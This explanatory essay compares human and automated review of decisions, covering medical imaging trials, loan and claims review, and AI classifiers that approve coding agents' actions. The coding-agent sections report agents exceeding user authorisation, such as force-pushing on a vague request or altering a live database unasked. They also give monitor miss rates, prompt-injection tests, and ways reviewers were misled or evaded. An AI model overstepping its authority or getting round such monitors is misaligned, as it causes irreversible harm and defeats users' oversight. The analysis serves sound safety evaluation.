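The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about whether to send a case for review. Suppose an applicant's payslip is blurred, and the software has a 60% chance of deciding correctly. Chow's rule flags the case. But if the loan officer sees the same blurred image and has only a 55% chance, her review makes an error more likely, and the bank should ask for a better copy. For the parents, the software is 99% confident but right only 40% of the time. An officer who is right 95% of the time would save €110 per case before the cost of her time, so learning to defer would send her those files.

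It could do so only after learning from past cases that included the officer's decisions and the right answers. If the bank's records count every refusal without an appeal as correct, the method will learn that the software handles parental leave very well. Learning to defer can therefore catch only the kinds of confident mistakes that someone has already discovered. The estimate of *h* is also reliable only for conditions like those in which the bank measured it. An officer who decides well without a recommendation on the screen may do worse with "refuse" at the top of it.

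### What hurried reviewers would have to catch

These methods can improve the flags, but the claims office still has to decide whether to rely on flags at all. As in the bank's case, exception-only review catches a share of the errors equal to the flag recall, *R*, times the detection rate on flagged cases, *D*(flagged). Confirm-each review catches *D*(all), the detection rate when reviewers read everything, so it catches more errors only if

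D(all) > R × D(flagged)

Suppose the office's software flags 500 of its 10,000 daily claims, including 120 of the 200 errors, which is a flag recall of 60%. Reviewers with a detection rate of 80% catch 96 of those errors, or 48% of the total. The same ten people have more than eight minutes for each flagged claim. If they read every claim instead, they would have 25 seconds for each and would need to catch more than 48% of the errors to do better.

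This comparison treats all errors as equally costly. If the 80 unflagged errors are much larger than the rest, the office should count euros instead of claims. It also assumes the detection rates are known, although they depend on how tired the reviewers are and which errors the system flags. Claims that confuse the software may also confuse people, as some of the commands in Anthropic's experiment did.

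A less obvious assumption is that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. Suppose they wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see. They would create about 4 new errors among the 380 correctly decided claims they see under exception-only review, and 98 among the 9,800 they see under confirm-each review. Confirm-each reviewers would then have to catch about 95% of the errors, rather than 48%, to end the day with fewer errors than exception-only review. Confirm-each review is much harder to justify if hurried reviewers make even occasional mistakes of this kind.

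The flag recall is the hardest number to find, and a more flattering one is often reported instead. This is the share of unflagged decisions that are correct, which medical researchers call the negative predictive value. Of the 9,500 unflagged claims, 9,420 are correct, so the office could truthfully advertise that 99.2% of its unflagged decisions are right, even though it misses two in five errors. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, gives a real example from 346 chest X-rays, four of which showed a collapsed lung. The AI found three of the four, so its flag recall was 75%, but its negative predictive value was 99.7%. A program that called every X-ray normal would have had a negative predictive value of 98.8%.

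The figure also changes with the sample. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on an AI framework that indicates how reliable its reading of a mammogram is. The framework found 93% of cancers and had a negative predictive value of 94.6%. In ordinary screening, which finds cancer in about one woman in 100 or fewer, calling every scan normal would give a value above 99%. The sample behind the 94.6% must have contained far more cancers, so that figure is a poor guide to how the framework would perform in a screening clinic.

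The office could also have reviewers check the flagged claims carefully and the others briefly. The share of errors caught would then be

R × D(flagged) + (1 − R) × D(unflagged)

If a brief look caught 10% of the 80 unflagged errors, the total caught would rise from 96 to 104. The largest trial of AI in breast screening used this kind of arrangement.

### A second reader for the riskiest scans

In some European screening programmes, two radiologists independently examine every mammogram, although the vast majority show no cancer (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for more tests, which is known as a recall (unrelated to flag recall). Breast screening is a good test of the comparison because many of the cancers that radiologists miss are found later.

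The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the second group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI to help detect suspicious areas. The AI-supported group required 44% fewer readings than the double-reading group.

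| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results and is the source for the other rows. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These cancers matter because finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit, since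 some of the extra ones might never have caused harm, whereas an interval cancer became noticeable without screening.

ecancer, a medical news site, reported that AI support reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The trial gives weaker support than that. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit a 35% fall and an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

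In the MASAI trial, a person still read every scan. The AI's score determined which scans got a second reader, so the first reader could still find a cancer in a scan the AI had scored low. The trial is therefore good evidence for moving reviewers' time towards risky cases, but it cannot show that low-scoring scans would be safe to leave unread.

Norwegian data suggest that the first reader mattered. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, on past scans from Norway's screening programme, MASAI's version of the software gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. About a quarter of the cancers in MASAI's control group were interval cancers. Combining these figures gives a flag recall of roughly 76%. If radiologists had read only the scans that scored 10, they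 could have found at most that share of the cancers, whereas MASAI's readers found 80.5%. This estimate is rough because it mixes data from two countries.

A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and to 44.5% of interval cancers. It was better than the older version at flagging cancers that people were already finding, but no better at flagging those they had missed. A hospital that measured flag recall only against its radiologists' own findings would have seen the improvement without learning that it didn't extend to missed cancers.

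### Scans that no radiologist reads

A programme that used to have two people read each scan can cut its readings by at most half if a person still reads every scan. MASAI came close to that limit. To cut readings further, a programme has to let some scans go without a human reader.

A Spanish trial called AITIC, published in March 2026, tested using AI scores to choose which of 31,301 women's breast scans radiologists would read. The AI strategy labelled scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a human reader, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Two radiologists with AI support read the remaining 11,384. Every scan also received two separate readings without AI, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women.

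The two strategies together found 252 cancers, and the AI had scored 11 of them as low risk. It had therefore flagged 241, and the supported radiologists caught 228 of those:

share of known cancers caught = 241/252 × 228/241 = 0.956 × 0.946 = 0.905

Standard double reading, in which two people read every case, caught 198 of the 252 cancers, or 78.6%. Exception-only review caught 30 more. Counting cancers that both strategies missed would lower both percentages but would not change that difference.

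However, the radiologists in the AI strategy both read fewer scans and had AI support when they read them. They might have found up to 11 more cancers if they had also read the low-risk scans, so the gain came from how they handled the flagged ones. Reading fewer scans may have contributed to this gain by reducing the low-prevalence effect, since known cancers in AITIC made up about 8 in 1,000 of all scans but 21 in 1,000 of those the AI flagged. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of the evidence on a similar use of AI, also raises the risk of this effect. The trial can't separate it from the effect of AI support.

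It does allow an estimate of the reading time saved for each cancer missed. The AI strategy avoided 39,834 readings and missed 11 cancers that the unaided readers found, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. De Vries and colleagues cite an average reading time of 59 seconds, so 3,600 readings take about 59 hours. By Chow's rule, two radiologists should read the low-risk scans only if finding one of those cancers at screening is worth more than 59 hours of reading. The true number of hours is probably higher, because nine of the 11 cancers were in scans made by tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional technique that takes longer to read.

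Raising the threshold also increases the proportion of unread scans that contain cancer. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* analysed data from 99,489 Norwegian women. Leaving scores of 1 to 5 unread would spare readers 55.4% of scans but miss 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found, or one for every 3,700 unread scans. Extending the rule to scores of 6 and 7 would spare them another 15,297 scans but miss 6 more cancers, or one for every 2,550 additional scans. A programme deciding whether to raise the threshold should compare its costs with the rate for the additional scans, because the average for all unread scans understates the risk of leaving those unread.

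AITIC's saving in readings also came with more call-backs. The rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about 220 more women had further tests, and 30 more cancers were found. This 14.8% increase exceeded the 5% that the trial allowed, so the call-back rate failed the trial's standard of not being meaningfully worse, although Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it met the standard. Call-backs take much longer than readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that an increase from 3.2% to 5.5% would add more work than a programme saves by replacing one of its two readers with AI. AITIC's increase was smaller, but it still means that radiologists' work fell by less than the 63.6% cut in readings.

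The trial has a more basic limit as evidence for leaving scans unread, because two people read every woman's scan and the cancers they found among the low-risk scans were treated as usual. No woman had only the AI strategy, so the trial could not compare interval cancers. A trial like MASAI, but with one group whose low-risk scans nobody reads, could make that comparison.

Regulators have already allowed software to report some medical images without a radiologist. MedImaging International (2022) reported that ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first fully autonomous medical imaging product with a CE mark, which allows it to be sold in the European Union. ChestLink reports a chest X-ray as normal when its confidence that there is no abnormality is very high. It combines a confidence threshold with a fixed rule, because it may issue only normal reports by itself. Radiologists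 can correct its false alarms, but they don't review the X-rays itconfidently reports as normal, so any abnormality it misses in those goes unreported in the patient's record.

Professional advice on breast screening is more cautious. *ESR Essentials*, which gives the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, concludes that AI can at least partly replace one of two readers, but nobody yet knows the best way to use it. English rules are stricter. According to NHS guidance, only a qualified and trained person can be responsible for evaluating a medical X-ray, and AI may support that decision but not replace it. A hospital in England could use ChestLink to sort its X-rays, but a person would still have to evaluate the ones it classified as normal.

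## AI systems that approve another AI's actions

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each released a feature in which a second AI model, rather than the user, decides whether a coding agent may take a risky action. The user decides on only some of the actions that the second model stops. In English hospitals, by contrast, a qualified person must evaluate every X-ray.

Anthropic's version is Claude Code's auto mode. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that at its launch in March 2026 it was an option for Team plans and needed an administrator's approval. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

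### From a file search to a blocked deletion

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and clean up old branches. (A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history. Some branches are on her own computer, and others are on a server she shares with colleagues.) Based on the account in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), her session might go like this:

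1. Claude searches the project for the test. Searching changes nothing, so it is on a fixed list of safe actions and happens immediately.
2. Claude edits the faulty code. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, because the developer can review them later in the project's history.
3. Claude runs the test, which takes a shell command. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project go to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and blocked. It first acts as a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It lets the test run.
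4. Claude lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete the old ones. The filter flags this, so the classifier examines the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. It blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the action is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on her own computer.
5. Claude receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue, such as deleting only the local branches.

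When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the developer and keeps working. It goes back to asking for her approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in the session. She can also write rules that forbid certain commands or always require her approval for them. Auto mode suspends any broad rule that lets all Python programs run, because those commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

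The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the file and web contents because they might include planted instructions. A separate program scans those contents and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

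Auto mode is a form of exception-only review with an extra filter. The bank's loan officer gets every flagged application, but in auto mode a flagged action normally goes back to the agent that proposed it, and the user has to decide only when the agent keeps getting blocked.

### What Codex and Cursor send to the user

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but cannot use the network. It must request permission to do anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user.

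*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

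Cursor's feature, also called Auto-review, is the default for new users. Its reviewer is a small model that can read project files before it decides, such as a script that a command would run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

Cursor's 7% is a share of chats and OpenAI's 3 in 10,000 is a share of actions, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If a chat contained 240 actions and each had a 3 in 10,000 chance of interrupting the user, about 7% of chats would have an interruption.

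| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, searching and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows | Commands covered by a list of permitted ones or by a sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | These, plus the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions | The action in context, and project files it chooses to open |
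| When the user has to decide | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, or when a rule requires it | When the agent finds no safer alternative, or wants to control an app on the user's computer | After some of the blocks |
| Share of overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones (number not given) | Not given |

Codex also abandons its current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature.

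### Nine misses in 52

At launch, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actions that Claude Code had taken for its own employees. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed 17% of them, or about 9.

The fast filter alone would have missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session would reach its limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with the second check. After that, the prompts that auto mode was meant to remove would return.

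Nine misses in a sample of 52 give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Other tests gave lower miss rates. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere. In August it missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic had also shown to 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. By contrast, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81% in an independent test of 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The researchers say that this was a different workload and that their result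 does not contradict Anthropic's 17%.

The miss rate depends as much on the cases as on the classifier, so a company that wants to know how many dangerous actions will get through would have to test the classifier on its own agents' work.

### When a vague request passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

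For example, a developer asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request). Claude decides to force-push, which overwrites the version of the branch on the server and can erase a colleague's work. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the request for a clean-up as permission, even though the developer never mentioned force-pushing. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action earlier.

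Anthropic had already instructed the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The company tried rewording the instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. People rarely spell out every step, so a classifier that required explicit consent for each one would block much of the work that users want done.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, sets a strict standard for approving dangerous actions. A user who wants Claude to force-push must name the branch, and saying "you can force-push" is not enough. The approval normally covers only that one action. This makes the rule clearer to users, but the classifier still has to apply it correctly.

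Some models are much better than others at judging whether an action is authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models that guard agents can tell authorised from unauthorised versions of the same operation. The small Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in only 4 of 24 pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor don't use these models, but the gap suggests that choosing a reviewer mainly for its speed and cost could make a company's system much less safe.

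### The case for replacing the prompts

The companies argue, for similar reasons, that agents are safer when an automated reviewer approves their actions instead of the user. They say users approve nearly every request, often without reading it, and some turn the checks off because the prompts are so frequent. An automated reviewer, they say, catches more dangerous actions, does equally well at the end of a long session, and interrupts so rarely that people leave it on. In April, thezvi's *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* accepted a modest version of this argument, saying that auto mode was not entirely safe but that clicking yes without thinking wasn't safe either.

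A high approval rate is weak evidence that people review badly. OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve, and OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reviewer is easy to work with. The planted commands are better evidence, because Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of them.

The claim about turning off checks is stronger. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with no permission requests. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, even perfect reviewers could have stopped at most 75% of them. A classifier that catches 83% of dangerous actions in every session would do slightly better, and real users are far from perfect reviewers.

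However, changing the default doesn't automatically reach the people who had turned off the checks. If a user has already chosen another starting mode, Claude Code keeps it and at most asks once whether she wants to switch. It switches without asking only those who never changed the setting, who had been approving actions by hand. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was meant for people who skip permission checks and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort. The case for making it everyone's default depends on later evidence that most people who approve by hand don't do it carefully.

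### Hurried users and careful ones

That evidence compares the classifier with hurried users. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In its March account, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

The experiment also tested people without their main advantage over the classifier, which is knowing what they want the agent to do. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they could recognise a dangerous command but had no intentions of their own to check it against. A developer who asked for a clean-up knows whether she meant a force-push, but the classifier has to infer this from her messages, and that is where Anthropic found most of the misses it examined. A fairer experiment would have developers supervise agents on their own work and count how many overreaching actions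 they stopped.

This advantage is unlikely to close the whole gap for people who don't read the prompts, because knowing what they want doesn't help them judge a command they haven't read. Nobody has published a comparison for people who do read them.

Auto mode might also encourage people to give agents more work, and so more chances to do harm. Anthropic advertises that users can leave Claude running for hours, and that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions in auto mode before more got through than under the testers' review. Compared with a careful user who misses 20%, it would have to attempt less than twice as many.

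### When the reviewer is a similar model

A reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. At launch, auto mode's classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models users could run as the agent. The classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but it may use the session's model if Sonnet 5 isn't available. OpenAI's reviewer is also a Codex agent.

OpenAI's defence is that the main agent is trying to finish a task and may treat a permission boundary as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic's results support the idea that instructions matter. With the same model and information, its classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless actions when told to err on the side of blocking and 0.4% after reasoning carefully. But different instructions don't give the reviewer knowledge that the main agent lacks. If a model mistakes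 a database for a test copy, another instance of it may well do the same.

Anthropic's 52 real cases are the most direct evidence on whether an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks, because Claude had already gone wrong in every case. A classifier from the same family of models still stopped about 43 of them, so the two don't make all the same mistakes. The sample can't show what happens when the agent, the classifier and the people around them all overlook a danger.

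Outside tests of a reviewer are useful only if they separate its contribution from the agent's. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing left to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewer can help, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

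Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted "more independent confirmation". OpenAI acknowledges that its testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Who reads the edits later

Auto mode lets Claude edit a project freely because someone can review the edits afterwards. That doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

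Anthropic's Claude Code team no longer requires a person to approve every change, according to *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, @IT's Japanese summary of a post that Anthropic published in October. A classifier sorts changes by risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation edits, need no human approval if they pass automated reviews and security checks. Medium-risk changes need approval from one person, and high-risk changes need approval from two.

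So one model can write a change, and others can check it and let it into the product, without anyone reading it. The team reports that between June and September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that developers had to reverse fell by over 40%. But the team has far more automated checks than most companies, including staged releases and a quick way to switch off faulty features. A small firm that adopts auto mode without these checks relies much more on somebody reading the edits.

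### Who sets the threshold

Organisations that use an AI reviewer can partly adjust how cautious it is. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organisation can name the servers and storage it trusts and replace the default rules about what to block. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy as open-source text, and companies can replace part of it.

But these settings mostly determine which actions the reviewer should stop. They don't let a customer choose how many misses to accept in return for fewer false alarms. Anthropic made that choice when it added the second check. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second check avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets about one more dangerous action through. As with Chow's rule, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. A needless block usually leads to only one retry, so the exchange could be a bad one for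 a company whose agents can reach its customer database, though it is a good one for a student's project.

Vendors can also change which actions they allow by default. In March, auto mode's default rules blocked Claude from pushing changes directly to "main", the shared version of a project. The current documentation lists pushing to the default branch, usually main, among the permitted actions, though the classifier still checks what a push contains. Most teams may prefer this. Those that don't can write a rule that restores the prompt, but only if they notice the change.

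In other cases the vendor's rules are stricter than the user might want. Codex users can approve one retry of a blocked action, but the reviewer may refuse it again. Auto mode always blocks some transfers of private data, so a user who wants to make one must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### Changes that people should still approve

Anthropic advises people who use auto mode to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Its documentation says auto mode is not "a replacement for review on sensitive operations". Anthropic also keeps manual approval as the starting mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health privacy.

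Some users already use automatic approval for some tasks and manual approval for others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once. He switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, and reads each review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands outright.

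The advice is hard to follow when a session becomes risky only after it has started. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database without being asked. A user who expected routine work would have had no reason to choose manual approval. A rule that always requires approval for certain commands is more dependable than relying on the user to remember to switch modes. People may also read approval prompts more carefully when they are rare, though none of the three companies has published a test of this.

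## Stepping in after the system has run alone

A developer whose coding agent runs in auto mode may hear nothing from it for an hour. Then the classifier blocks a third action in a row, and the agent prompts her to decide what to do. She can answer well only if she knows what the agent has done since she last looked and is good enough at the work to judge its next step. She can lose track of what the agent has done while she spends an hour on something else, and her skills may weaken after years of leaving the work to agents.

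### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the problem its classic form. Her five-page paper concerns the people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Its central argument goes like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to a person.
2. People keep a skill by using it, and routine work provides most of the practice.
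3. A person who only supervises therefore gradually loses the skill.
4. She has to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.
5. So she is least prepared when the system most needs her.

Bainbridge supports the claim about practice with studies of plant operators. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the plant moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. An operator who has spent years only watching the controls may have become a beginner again. If the plant swings back and forth after he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his correction. His knowledge of the plant also fades when he doesn't use it.

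The argument applies less well to exception-only review. Some flagged cases are hard for the software but easy for a person, and a loan officer who reviews 500 flagged applications a month gets plenty of practice. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day gain experience as part of their normal work. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

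Even a busy officer practises only on the cases the software sends him. If it is always confident about gaps in payslips, he may go years without judging one. He could remain very good at blurred documents and unusual incomes while forgetting what parental leave looks like in a file, and his overall record would not show this.

### Losing track within an hour

Operators lose situation awareness first. Bainbridge describes what a plant operator keeps in mind during a shift as a set of predictions and decisions about the plant, rather than a list of readings. This takes time to build, and operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who answers an alarm starts without that preparation.

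Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested how people handled a navigation task after an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, had helped them with it and then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept while the system worked was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was that people had passively received answers instead of working them out. This differs from complacency, because a person can look at every answer and still remember little about a situation she never had to think through.

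How much the delay found in the experiment matters depends on whether the situation can wait. A flagged loan application can wait in a queue, and its file contains most of what the officer needs. A coding agent also waits after asking a question, but the developer may have to read through hundreds of steps to understand the question. Experienced users who interrupt their agents more often may already know some of those steps.

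Bainbridge's advice depends on how easily a process can be shut down and how quickly a failure develops. If shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person can use that time to work out what has happened. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the process should not be built.

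### Losing the skill over months

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, distinguish skill loss from automation bias and complacency. Switching off a hospital's AI stops a radiologist from following its wrong suggestions or failing to check its output, but it doesn't restore her ability to spot a faint tumour if she has lost it.

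Casner and colleagues studied pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers flying with a high level of automation. The pilots were rusty at controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments, but largely competent. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next steps and recognising when an instrument had failed. Macnamara and colleagues infer that AI may erode skills faster than an autopilot does, because it takes over more of the judgement. They also suspect that experts won't notice, because a surgeon who keeps operating successfully with AI gets no sign of how she would manage without it.

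In 2024 they knew of no research that had measured how AI assistants affect their users' skill. The following year, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during the examination. The doctors still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted work from the three months before the change with unassisted work from the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

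| Period and type of examination | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) say the pattern is consistent with a skill weakening from lack of use.

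The result has other possible explanations. The study was observational, so the patients examined before and after the change may have differed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that doctors may have found less because they were tired. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, which suggests that something besides lost skill changed.

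The speed of the fall is also puzzling, because the doctors still did almost half of the later examinations without AI. Three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations, but it is long enough to form a habit of searching less carefully, which might be easier to reverse. The study did not follow the doctors for long enough to show whether they recovered. It also concerned AI that helps with every case, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a reviewer of exceptions would decline.

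### Where the sharp drop lies

In a 2014 meta-analysis, researchers combined 18 experiments to see how the benefits and drawbacks of automation change as the system takes over more of the work. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely the results followed that ranking. A score of 1 means that a result always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

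| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but made recovery from a failure worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation also reduced workload, but this result was of borderline statistical significance, and two of the 12 experiments pointed strongly in the opposite direction. Because the method used only rankings, it measured how consistent an effect was but not how large.

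The sharpest drop came between software that analyses information and software that also selects an action. In the six experiments that covered both kinds, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery by hand. Only two of the six measured recovery, so the evidence for the second figure is weak. Still, a plausible explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation well enough to choose.

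For the bank, the line is between software that turns payslips into a risk score and software that recommends a refusal. Confirm-each review is already past that line if the loan officer sees "refuse" when he opens the file. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to let officers decide before they see a recommendation. It is much weaker evidence that moving from confirm-each to exception-only review makes officers worse at taking over, because the software selects the action in both.

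Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among experienced operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. On their measure, awareness improved with more automation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a group that includes three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study had tested the wrong kind of failure. In the simulation, a valve in the plant stuck while the computerised procedures that helped the operators kept working. Good assistance should help people cope with a stuck valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistance itself fails. They added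 that the study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did point to out-of-the-loop problems. They concede that few studies have used real operators and that it is still unknown whether the effect holds in complex workplaces.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* summarises the official British inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about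 one minute to decide, and they fired.

According to the British summary, the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, which is closer to approving a decision than to failing to veto one in automatic mode. In either mode, the crew could have saved the Tornado only by doubting the computer's classification.

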